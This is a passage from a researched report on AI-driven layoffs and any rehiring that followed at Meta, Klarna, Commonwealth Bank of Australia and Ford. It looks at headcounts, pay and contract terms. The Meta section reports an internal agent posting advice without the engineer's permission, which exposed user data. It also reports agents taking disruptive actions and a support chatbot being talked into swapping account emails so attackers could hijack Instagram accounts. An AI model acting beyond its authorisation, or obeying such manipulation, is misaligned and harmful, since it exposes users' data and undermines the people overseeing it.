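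3.2 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 2.35.

An increase of 36% is still large for a company whose workforce was about 1% smaller than a year before. If AI caused all of it and features are a fair measure of output, Meta could have produced the previous year's features with

1 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 74%

of the staff, a cut of about 26%. This is close to the overall reduction that the human resources executive projected, but nowhere near enough for a team that loses 60% of its people. It is also a generous estimate. Many employees do not build features, and a count of features gives a small new button the same weight as a major product.

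The extra code also coincided with more failures. Infrastructure teams saw "reliability warning signs" as early as March. In April an employee warned in an internal post that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year, and the total time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%, so the average incident took about 21% more staff time. Meta declined to comment on these figures.

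In March, an agent caused trouble at Meta without changing any code. According to TechCrunch's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an agent to help analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's permission. The employee followed its bad advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data for two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

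The problems became public in June, when hackers used Meta's new AI customer support chatbot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account. They did not need a password. Gergely writes that a person could ask the chatbot to replace the email address on someone else's account.

AI-written code may not explain the whole rise in incidents. Code changes grew much faster than incidents, so there were fewer major incidents per change than a year earlier. Gergely writes that Meta also moved 20–30% of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams to AI training work, on top of the layoffs, and that some of those engineers had critical knowledge of their teams' systems. The layoffs and most of the transfers came in May, so they cannot explain the warnings in March and April, but they may have made later incidents harder to prevent and fix.

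### Staff who feared they were training their replacements

Meta's employees had good reason to suspect that it wanted to automate their jobs. It installed mandatory software on US employees' devices to record keystrokes and mouse movements, so that AI agents could learn to use computers as people do. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* compared this to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing factory workers' movements so that managers could standardise their work and give it to cheaper labour. Platformer thought that most employees would notice no effect at first, but that the system might eventually replace them.

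Meanwhile, many of the engineers Meta had transferred were writing software puzzles to train AI, and some complained that the work was repetitive. Employees filled internal forums with criticism, and efforts to organise a union gained support. In the company's half-yearly staff survey, favourable responses fell from 74% to 55%.

Meta then paused the tracking in June and let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams. These returns are the closest thing to rehiring in the Reuters account, but the engineers had never left Meta, and there is no report that their pay changed.

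### Why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave

The Next Web writes that Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan "when the technology did not deliver", but Reuters said it could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. By 19 May his employees were in revolt, some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI, and internal data suggested that agents were falling short. Any of these could have influenced him.

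Some of the best-known evidence against the agents appeared after Zuckerberg had cancelled the November layoffs. Bosworth published his comparison of code and features in June, the same month that hackers exploited the support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Zuckerberg may have seen earlier versions of the internal figures, but the takeovers cannot have been a reason for his decision.

At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg said that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to the Reuters report quoted in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026). When executives began planning the restructuring in January and February, he said, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Their main worry was that Meta would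 adapt too slowly.

Marneedi's headline goes further than Zuckerberg's quoted remarks. He said that agents had improved more slowly than he expected and that Meta's bets on its new structure had not succeeded yet. In those remarks, he did not call the May layoffs a mistake or suggest that Meta needed the 8,000 people back. He still expected the technology to bring benefits within three to six months.

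### Whether any of the 8,000 came back

There appears to be no public report that Meta has rehired anyone it laid off in May, as an employee or a contractor, and no figure for what it might have offered them. Those layoffs went ahead in full. The November wave counts as a cancelled cut, because Meta dropped it before anyone lost a job.

Some of the 8,000 could have returned without anyone outside the company noticing. In Visier's records of layoffs at large employers, 5.3% of laid-off workers returned to their employer within 15 months. At that rate, about 420 of the 8,000 would return to Meta by August 2027, too few to stand out in the company's staff numbers. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, but this still included about 8,000 people affected by the May cut. Meta said most of them would drop out of the count by the end of September. Without them, it had about 67,500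 employees.

Meta also had less need to rehire than a company that had dismissed everyone with the relevant experience. If an important engineer had moved to AI training, their old team could get them back through an internal transfer. If the engineer was among the 8,000, the team would have to recruit, and the engineer could ask for more money.

A March 2026 report that Meta was adding people back is not evidence of rehiring after these layoffs, which came two months later. The report also fits poorly with Meta's own figures. Its headcount fell by 879 in three months, from 78,865 at the end of December 2025 (fourth-quarter results; Meta, 2026) to 77,986 at the end of March (first-quarter results; Meta, 2026). Meta was also laying people off in March, as Futurism's *Grim Zucker* reported. Its headcount was still 1% higher than a year before, and it may have been hiring for some teams while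 cutting others.

The evidence of a rebound is better for Meta's earlier layoffs. The company cut about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, and Gergely writes that by 2025 it had hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount. He calls this rehiring, but the headcount doesn't show whether the same people returned.

The people Meta hired in 2025 do not seem to have been cheap. HR Dive reported that Meta's spending on employee pay grew faster in the third quarter of that year because of technical hires, particularly AI specialists. A company that replaces dismissed staff with people who have scarcer skills can return to its old headcount with a higher pay bill. That is the opposite of what Forrester forecast, but it doesn't show what returning employees were paid.

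### Staffing and agents since August

In September Meta began to restore some of the management jobs it had removed. It asked some employees in its Applied AI division whether they would like to become managers again, according to Tronco, who cites a Business Insider report based on four people familiar with the matter. Meta had moved roughly 7,000 people to the new division, including some former managers who had taken jobs without staff to supervise.

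The pod leaders' lack of formal authority as managers may explain the change. Unit heads with 30 to 50 people relied on them to run the daily work. One pod leader complained internally of having no management training and no access to the tools for rating staff.

The May layoffs had hit managers disproportionately, so some of those who lost their jobs could presumably have done this work. Meta instead asked people it still employed, as dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) also reports. In the terms used for other employers, Meta was refilling jobs without rehiring anyone. The move was voluntary and limited to one division, and neither the number of managers nor their pay is public.

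Meta is still pursuing AI agents. Around the time of the Reuters investigation, it moved its staff to the messaging service Slack so that agents could work together more easily, according to Gergely. In October Meta (2026) announced the launch of Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable AI systems. Zuckerberg said that Meta's investments were paying off and that he was seeing "velocity across the board".

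His disappointment in July was with the agents available in the first half of 2026, and AI models have improved considerably since then. He expected benefits in three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. No newer version of Bosworth's comparison between code and features appears to be public, so it is hard to tell whether Meta's agents can now do what the plan required. A team that could not manage with 60% fewer people in May might be able to a year later, with better agents.

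Meta still has a financial reason to cut staff. Its revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, but it spent $34.9 billion on capital investment, which left its free cash flow at negative $2.1 billion. It plans to create a new class of shares in January 2027, partly to help pay employees. Zuckerberg's promise of no more company-wide layoffs covers only 2026 and does not rule out cuts to individual teams.

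## Klarna: customer service work returns on new terms

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, used AI to automate the work of customer service agents who were employed by outside contractors, not by Klarna. When it began recruiting in 2025, it offered a different kind of contract and mostly looked for different people. Klarna has still become a standard example of an employer that replaced people with AI and then wanted them back, and both Bussewitz and Hong cited it in the autumn of 2026.

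### The work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its new customer service chatbot, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In its first month the chatbot handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average, according to CX Dive, a customer service trade publication.

The figure of 700 workers was an estimate of workload, not a count of people who had lost their jobs. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained it in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought its customer service from large outside providers, and the number of agents it needed had fallen from about 3,000 on average to a little more than 2,000. It expected to spend $40 million less on these providers that year than it had originally budgeted.

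The suppliers decided what happened to the agents. A call centre company that needs 700 fewer people for Klarna can dismiss them or have them answer calls for another client, such as an airline. There appears to be no public record of which agents lost work, where they went or what they had earned.

The chatbot's two-thirds share of chats makes it sound as if Klarna had automated most of its customer service. On Siemiatkowski's figures, however, the chatbot had taken over only

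700 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 23%

of the agents' work. Both figures can be right, because the chatbot presumably handled the quick questions, and customers also phone and send emails. Telling someone when a payment is due takes a minute or two. If a customer finds that a stranger has been shopping in their name, an agent could spend an hour on the case. Even when Klarna was most enthusiastic about its chatbot, it still relied on more than 2,000 human agents.

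Klarna had also laid off about 800 of its own staff in 2022, and some accounts conflate the two events. CX Dive wrote that Klarna "went all in on AI, laid off workers and paused hiring". Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the 2022 layoffs followed a change in investor sentiment and that none of those 800 people were customer service agents. The hiring freeze, however, was related to AI. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left.

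### What Siemiatkowski admitted in 2025

Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg on 8 May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human.

Many journalists took this as an admission that the chatbot had failed. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, wrote that Klarna was recruiting humans again after the AI approach lowered quality. But in the quoted sentence Siemiatkowski blamed cost-cutting, by which he may have meant cheap outsourcing as well as AI. He told Bloomberg that he hoped the new recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, but he did not propose to replace the chatbot.

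Klarna has not published a measure of how far quality fell. In 2024 Siemiatkowski said customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, and repeat enquiries had dropped by 25%. Klarna was still quoting the 25% figure in May 2025. These results are compatible with his later complaint, because an average can look good while a minority of customers with difficult problems get poor help. The satisfaction comparison also favours the chatbot if it mostly gets easy questions.

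Less than two weeks after the interview, March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had tried to correct the impression that he had changed his mind about AI. In June, he told an audience at the SXSW festival in London that "two things can be true at the same time". Davis (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* that he said AI had helped to reduce costs and presented human support as a premium service.

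Klarna had started looking for freelancers before the interview, so the trial Siemiatkowski described was already under way. The company posted one advertisement, *Freelance Operations Consultant* (2025), on 14 February, and in March it was advertising customer service work by the hour.

### Who took the new jobs

The trial had two recruits at the time of the Bloomberg interview. Deccan Chronicle's *Klarna’s AI Revolution* reports that Klarna hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and keen Klarna users. Klarna spokesperson Clare Nordstrom told CX Dive that the company was bringing in "highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs".

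None of these groups is obviously made up of former call centre agents. The figure in The Independent's *Klarna's AI replaced 700 workers* (2025) was an estimate of workload, but the headline continues "It now wants some of them back", as if there were 700 people Klarna could invite to return. There is no public evidence that Klarna contacted anyone who had previously answered its customers' questions, or that any of the recruits had done so.

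Klarna's 2025 advertisement for a *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* listed experienced customer service professionals among suitable candidates, so former agents could still have applied. But applicants had to live in Sweden and speak Swedish as a native language, which probably excluded most of the agents who had worked for Klarna's suppliers. By June 2026 Klarna had dropped customer service experience from its description of suitable candidates.

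In September 2025, *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reported that Klarna had also moved people from marketing, engineering and legal teams to customer support. The story came from Business Insider, which cited three employees. According to the extract in Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*, Klarna had told staff that it no longer required their roles and redirected them through an internal talent pool. These workers never left the company, so Klarna did not rehire them. No figures appear to be public on whether they kept their previous salaries.

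In November 2026 Klarna told Fortune that it needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases". Hong reported that the company had begun to hire a "small number" of highly skilled people directly, to find out where customers most valued a human touch. "Directly" probably means without an outsourcing company, since Klarna advertised freelance work rather than employment.

Klarna gave no exact number, but a small number is a long way from the few thousand agents it had hoped to replace. If it wanted to replace 2,000 full-time agents working 160 hours a month with freelancers working 100 hours, it would need

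2,000 × 160 ÷ 100 = 3,200 freelancers.

Eighteen months after the interview, nothing public suggests that Klarna was anywhere near that.

### Automation continued

The chatbot kept its share of the work while Klarna recruited. Nordstrom said in May 2025 that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of all customer enquiries, and no newer share appears to be public. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). That is 22% more than the original 700, though some of the increase may reflect growth in Klarna's customer base.

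Klarna has also continued to shrink its own workforce. It had roughly 4,000 employees when Siemiatkowski spoke to CBS News in 2024. That August, he talked about cutting that to around 2,000, with no deadline (Fortune, 2024). By February 2026, Klarna had about 3,000 employees, and he expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030 (Fortune, 2026).

He did not foresee layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year anyway. Klarna could even replace half of them and still reach the target. Its workforce would then shrink by 10% a year, and after four years it would have

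3,000 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1,970 employees.

In February 2026 Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022, while revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 figure. Revenue per employee makes the company look more automated than it is, because it presumably excludes the agents at outside suppliers. If Klarna still used 2,000 of these agents alongside its 3,000 employees, revenue per worker would be about $740,000.

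Revenue per employee also does not measure pay. Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that he wanted existing employees to earn more as revenue grew, but his promise did not cover outsourced agents or freelancers.

Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. This spending grew more slowly than revenue, which rose 27%, but faster than the number of active consumers, which rose 8%, so Klarna spent about 5% more per consumer. Some of that increase may have paid for better human support, but the category also covers other operations, and Klarna does not separate the cost of people from the cost of AI.

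These figures show a division of work more than a reversal. As in 2024, the chatbot answers most enquiries and people handle the harder ones. Klarna did change its view of how good the human service should be and, for a small number of people, the contract. Its new job title, "Customer Trust and Experience Consultant", fits Gartner's forecast that companies would hire for similar work under different names.

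### Freelance terms and an hourly rate

Siemiatkowski compared the new jobs to Uber, whose drivers use their own cars and decide when to work. Klarna's freelancers likewise work remotely on their own computers and choose their hours. Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2026), an advertisement posted in June, describes a more demanding job than the comparison suggests, with an expected workload of around 100 hours a month and at least 75 hours of onboarding in the first two to three weeks.

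The 2025 and 2026 advertisements show how the offer changed:

| | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate | 400 kronor an hour | From 400 kronor an hour, before value added tax |
| Bonuses | Could bring pay up to 1,000 kronor an hour | A scheme "in the works", with no amount |
| Experience | Customer service, operations, finance or business, or at least a year of university | Technology, operations, finance or business, or at least a year of university |
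| Languages | Native Swedish and business English | Business English and fluency in at least one of 12 languages |
| Location | Sweden | Sweden |

The basic rate was the same in March 2025, in Klarna's October 2025 advertisement and in June 2026, although the word "from" means Klarna may pay some people more. The maximum of 1,000 kronor had gone. It is unclear how much this change cost freelancers, because Klarna has not published how many of them ever earned a bonus.

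At 100 hours a month, the basic rate comes to 40,000 kronor, or about $3,900 at the exchange rate Fortune used in August 2024. An employee on 400 kronor an hour would be considerably better off than a freelancer. Klarna requires its freelancers to register as self-employed, which means that they pay their own social contributions and get no holiday pay. A Swedish employer normally pays contributions of about 31% on top of wages, and holiday pay of at least 12%. For the same 400 kronor, it could therefore give an employee a wage of about

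400 ÷ (1.31 × 1.12) ≈ 270 kronor an hour.

The freelancer must also supply a suitable computer and a headset. The advertisement lists the hours Klarna expects but does not guarantee a minimum amount of paid work. If fewer customers call one month, Klarna can save money by giving freelancers fewer hours, whereas it would still owe an employee a salary.

Neither Klarna nor its suppliers appear to have published the earlier agents' wages, so this pay can't be compared with theirs directly. Klarna's savings give an indirect estimate. If Klarna avoided $40 million in supplier costs by needing 700 fewer agents, each agent had cost it about $57,000 a year, or about $32 an hour assuming 1,800 hours of work a year. The November 2025 figures, $60 million for 853 agents, give about $39 an hour, if the $60 million is a yearly saving.

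The freelance rate of 400 kronor was also worth about $39. Klarna therefore seems to pay at least as much for an hour of freelance work as it paid its suppliers for an hour of an agent's work. The agents must have earned less than that, because the suppliers' fees also had to cover supervisors, offices, payroll taxes and profit.

Even after the adjustment for contributions and holidays, the freelancers probably earn more than the outsourced agents did. Their equivalent wage of 270 kronor is about $27 an hour. To pay an agent that much, the supplier would have had to spend between 69% and 84% of its price on the agent's wages. This is possible at the lower end, but it would have left the supplier little for its other costs and profit. The estimate is rough, and the two groups may have lived in countries with very different living costs.

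On this evidence, Klarna does not fit Forrester's forecast that work would return offshore or at lower wages. Klarna advertised in Sweden, a high-wage country, for people to serve customers in a dozen languages, and it probably offered them more per hour than the agents they were meant to replace had earned. It also wanted better-educated people for harder cases, so the higher rate does not mean the same agents could have returned for more money. The freelancers gave up paid holidays and a guaranteed income in return for that rate.

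## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a union gets 45 job cuts withdrawn

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and on 21 August CBA withdrew the cuts. The employees could keep their existing jobs, so unlike Klarna's freelancers, they did not need new contracts.

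### The voice bot and the call figures

CBA's voice bot went live on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot identifies what callers need and passes them to a specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. CBA said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and that the bank no longer needed 45 roles in its Customer Service Direct team.

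Even if the bot did reduce calls by that much, it is hard to see how this freed 45 people. The reduction comes to

2,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 44 calls a week for each of them,

or about nine per working day. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. To keep 45 people busy, the average call would have to last 51 minutes. The bot may also have shortened the remaining calls by sorting callers before they reached an agent, which could explain part of the gap. CBA does not appear to have published its calculation.

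The union's members said calls were increasing. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review, reports that CBA insisted the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week but eventually conceded that they had risen.

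Both claims could be true. Suppose customers make 50,000 calls a week and the bot handles 2,000, leaving 48,000 for the staff. If calls then rise to 55,000 and the bot still handles 2,000, the staff must answer 53,000, more than before the bot arrived, and the bank would need more people.

CBA had about 2,400 call centre employees, according to heise's *Bank in Australia brings employees back after AI expulsion*, so the 45 whose jobs it cut were less than 2% of the total. A lasting 2% increase in calls would have been enough to keep all 45 busy.

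### How the union challenged the cuts

The Finance Sector Union first asked CBA to justify its decision. In *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the union says the bank gave no evidence for the 2,000 figure and would not explain how it had selected the roles. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union went to the Commission in August, arguing that CBA was not being transparent about call volumes.

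The union had a legal basis for its challenge because CBA's Australian staff work under an enterprise agreement, a binding collective contract on pay and conditions. Clause 36, quoted in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA sacking Australian workers while hiring for the same role in India*, treats a job as redundant in any of three situations:

- CBA no longer requires anyone to do the work, or a substantial part of it.
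- CBA requires the work to be done in a place beyond reasonable commuting distance.
- A restructuring splits some or all of the duties among other jobs.

CBA had argued that the bot reduced the need for people to answer calls. That was hard to maintain if staff were working overtime and team leaders were answering the phones. When CBA backed down, it said the roles "were not redundant", using the agreement's term.

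Australian employers must also consult their staff about major changes. The model clause for enterprise agreements (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) applies when an employer has definitely decided on a major change, including a change of technology, that is likely to affect employees significantly. CBA's own clause may differ in its details. Consultation gives employees time to question the employer's reasons before anyone leaves, though they cannot veto the change.

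The Commission usually starts with conferences between the two sides, and it can impose a decision only if the agreement allows it to. CBA withdrew the cuts on 21 August, four days before the next hearing was due, so the Commission did not have to rule on the call figures.

It is unclear how much the approaching hearing influenced the bank. Heise attributes the reversal mainly to social pressure after the announcement. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* describes a three-week review, during which managers would have seen call volumes stay high. They might have changed their minds without a tribunal, though the union's demand for the figures made them harder to ignore.

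A CBA spokesperson admitted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said more specifically that management had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

The bank did not say the bot had failed, although TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* concluded that the bots could not handle the workers' tasks. CBA was still pursuing AI, and had recently announced a partnership with OpenAI to detect scams and fraud and personalise its services.

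CBA later dropped plans to cut 11 more roles, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*. Five were in the team that deals with mortgage brokers, five were in consumer finance, and one was a digital accessibility manager. Nothing indicates that CBA had blamed AI for those cuts.

### What the 45 employees were offered

CBA apologised to the employees and let them stay in their current role, move to another job at the bank, or leave with the severance package it originally offered. It does not appear to have published how many people chose each option.

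Neither the bank nor the union said publicly whether the employees would keep their pay and length of service, but those who stayed in their roles almost certainly kept both. CBA was still consulting on the affected roles when Reuters covered the cuts in July, and in August it offered people the chance to "continue" in them. Their employment had not ended, so there was no new contract that could set a lower wage. Anyone who chose a different job at CBA may have moved to a different salary.

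Some of the 45 workers had been at the bank for decades, according to the union. In Australia, severance pay and long-service leave depend on length of service.

CBA cancelled the cuts before anyone had to leave, so probably none of the 45 workers was rehired. TechRadar nevertheless wrote that the bank would rehire them, and heise wrote in its headline that the bank was bringing them back.

The employees would have been in a weaker position if CBA had discovered its mistake after they left. The bank could have advertised the jobs to anyone, and former employees might have returned as new starters, without their accumulated service. The enterprise agreement would still have limited how far CBA could cut pay for jobs in Australia. But it would not normally cover an Indian subsidiary's staff, so the bank could have saved much more by hiring there. Forrester's forecast included this kind of offshore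 hiring, and the union alleged that something similar was already happening.

### The jobs in India

The union said CBA was hiring for similar roles with messaging duties at CBA India, its subsidiary in Bangalore, while planning to cut the 45 roles. CBA denied that it was moving jobs offshore. There appears to be no public evidence, such as job descriptions or hiring numbers, showing whether the Indian staff were to do the 45 employees' work.

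The Commission did examine the connection with India for a different group of employees. In June 2025 CBA announced 283 redundancies in technology and retail banking, although the Finance Sector Union initially put the number at 304. The union found that almost 70 jobs recently advertised at CBA India had the same titles as jobs cut in Australia. This was a good reason to ask questions but weak evidence of replacement, because the titles included "Software Engineer" and "Engineering Manager", and two software engineers at the same bank may work on unrelated systems.

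CBA at first denied that it was replacing any of the 283 jobs overseas. According to the Finance Sector Union's *We've held CBA to account*, the tribunal case then led the bank to explain in writing how the Australian and Indian jobs differed, answer questions from union members and review the redundancies. The review found that jobs in India were replacing two of the 283:

2 ÷ 283 ≈ 0.7%.

Both were product owner roles, which involve deciding what a software team should work on next. Ell reports in *CBA under pressure over redundancies* that the bank's explanation was that most of the team and its work were already in India. CBA said it regretted not recognising the transfer earlier.

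The true number may be higher, since the bank did the review itself. It also removed 30 advertisements for jobs in India that shared titles with the Australian jobs. The union took this as a sign that the bank had something to hide, but it may only have wanted to end the dispute.

Robbie (2025), in *'These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny'*, calls the outcome a judgment, whereas CBA described it as a memorandum from the Commission to the two sides. The Commission recommended that CBA work with the union to improve transparency. There appears to be no public ruling that the bank breached its agreement. The redundancy clause may even have favoured CBA, because it covers work that the bank requires at a distant location. The union answered that nothing required these jobs to be in India and that CBA was moving them to get cheaper labour.

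Figures the union took from CBA's reporting show the bank's workforce growing in India and shrinking in Australia. CBA India grew from 2,854 employees in 2022 to 5,630 in 2024 and 6,788 in 2025. Between 2022 and 2024 it gained 2,776 people, while the Australian workforce fell by 2,581, from 38,153 to 35,572, according to the union. The union describes that fall as 4%, but its headcounts give almost 7%, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

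The similar size of the two changes suggests that the same work may have moved, but does not prove it, because a bank could close branches in Australia while building new software in India. *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'* (Chalmers, 2025) reports that CBA's chief executive, Matt Comyn, did acknowledge that many of about 2,000 recently added roles were in India, where the bank was expanding its technology team.

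The two confirmed transfers are also poor examples of what Forrester forecast, because there is no report that CBA blamed AI for those job cuts. It did blame AI for the 45 customer service cuts, but those jobs stayed in Australia.

### More cuts in 2026

In February 2026, CBA moved to cut about 300 roles, most of them in technology, as it introduced a A$90 million programme to train staff in AI and prepare them for other jobs. A later round covered about 120 jobs. Only six positions were directly affected by automation, according to the abstract of Henderson's *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (2026).

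In July CBA announced another 276 cuts, including 176 in technology and engineering. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026) reports that the bank's reasons were workflow automation, organisational realignment, streamlining and the consolidation of existing functions. The union had again found advertisements for similar jobs in India and lodged a formal dispute with the bank. CBA denied that the jobs were going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*.

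These reasons are harder to challenge than the 2025 claim about the voice bot. The union could compare that claim's specific number of calls with what its members saw every day, but "streamlining" gives it no number to check. If the 2025 definition of redundancy still applied, CBA could also declare a job redundant after splitting its duties among other employees, even if all the work remained. There appears to be no report that the bank has withdrawn any of the 2026 cuts.

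Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that a further round of job cuts in September covered more than 172 technology roles and brought the year's total to over 1,000 by the union's count. CBA said more than 500 people whose roles it had cut that year had moved to other jobs at the bank. If both figures cover the same cuts, around half of those affected stayed. The bank gave no figures for their pay before and after the move.

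By November, a parliamentary committee had called the heads of Australia's four largest banks to two days of hearings, where it planned to question them about AI and offshoring. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) gives the union's estimate that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs had disappeared in two years. The total includes jobs lost to AI, jobs moved abroad and cuts made for other reasons.

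CBA and the union were meanwhile negotiating a new enterprise agreement. The union wanted pay to rise by 5% a year. In September it said that CBA had offered staff either no guaranteed increase or a total of 2.5% over three years. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, an employee who received the 2.5% would end the three years with

1.025 ÷ 1.025³ ≈ 95%

of their original purchasing power. Any of the 45 who kept their jobs could therefore still take a real pay cut of about 5% if the bank's offer covered them and became the final agreement.

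## Ford and IBM: hiring veterans back, and hiring juniors instead

Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees. It appears on lists of employers that dismissed people because of AI and then had to take them back, but there is no public evidence that any of these engineers had lost a job to AI. IBM appears on the same lists, but the story that it fired 8,000 people and rehired as many seems to come from a 2023 forecast. Both companies are still relevant to pay, because Ford recruited experienced people, who tend to be expensive, while IBM plans to recruit beginners.

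### What Ford's quality software missed

Ford's executives described the hiring to reporters on 24 June 2026, the day before the research firm JD Power published its yearly ranking of new-car quality. They said Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted.

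Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements. These are the written rules a part must meet, such as the temperature a hose has to withstand. Ford does not appear to have described the software in detail, but Poon's remark suggests that at least some of it checked designs before the company built anything.

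Software of this kind depends on the rules and examples that people give it. Suppose an engineer designs an electrical connector for the underside of a truck that meets every written rule. A colleague with 30 years' experience remembers that road salt ruined a similar connector after three winters. If nobody wrote that down, the software may well approve the part. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026), Poon gave a similar explanation: experienced workers had left before they could pass their knowledge on to the systems.

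The veterans now run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for weak points before a design reaches the factory. Ford (2026) compares them to internal auditors and says they are free from daily production schedules. They also train younger engineers and have reprogrammed the AI tools.

The engineers Ford hired did not replace the cameras on its assembly lines, though TTNews' headline suggests otherwise by calling the engineers "quality inspectors". The cameras are a separate system that Ford still uses. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes them as ordinary smartphones that photograph hose and electrical connections while AI software looks for faults. The software alerts the operator to any fault it finds, so the operator can correct it before the part moves down the line. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants.

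A Ford spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI had also been "an important part of our quality gains", alongside the technical expertise of its teams. Ford has an interest in defending its investment in AI, but it did expand its use of AI while hiring the veterans. According to The Next Web, it added more than 100,000 AI-powered automated tests for vehicle software and created a 40-person software quality team.

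### Who the 350 engineers were

It is unclear how many of the 350 had worked for Ford before. TTNews reports that "many" were former employees and that others came from suppliers. The Next Web writes that Ford "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" the engineers, although its headline says Ford rehired all 350. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* reproduces a statement that Ford sent to the car news site Motor1 after the first reports appeared. It said Ford had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" and did not mention anyone returning.

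Only the former employees among the 350 were rehires. Galhotra's remark that Ford "brought back technical specialists" supports reports that some of them had worked there before, but the company does not appear to have published a number for any of the groups.

In its own account of 25 June, Ford said it had hired "roughly 300" veteran engineers, but a spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company had "hired" more than 350. The other 50 or so may have been promotions, which would mean the spokesperson was using "hired" loosely.

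Several writers went further and said Ford had dismissed these people because of AI. The summary of *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) says Ford hired 300 engineers "after laying them off for AI". *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) says Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter essay, says Ford let the veterans go after giving their work to automated systems.

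Ford's executives said nothing in the published accounts that supports this. The Next Web reports that Poon was vague about why the experienced engineers had left, and notes that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020. Some of the veterans may have lost their jobs in those cuts. Others may have retired or taken buyouts, as people with decades of service often do. Ford does not appear to have said that any of the 350 left because of AI.

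The timing also makes AI an unlikely reason for some of the departures. If Ford began hiring the veterans three years before the briefing, the first arrived around mid-2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Any former employees among them had left Ford before most companies began attributing layoffs to this kind of AI. However, Ford's automated quality systems may be older than ChatGPT, so the dates do not rule out AI as a reason.

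Some accounts also compress the three years. Hong writes that Ford hired and promoted all 350 in June 2026, and Bradley's headline says that it had to hire the engineers back "pretty quickly". On average Ford added

350 ÷ 36 ≈ 10 engineers a month.

That looks more like a long recruitment campaign than a sudden retreat from AI. It was also small compared with the number of people who had left. Even if all 350 had come from the 5,300 lost positions, the share who returned would be

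350 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 6.6%.

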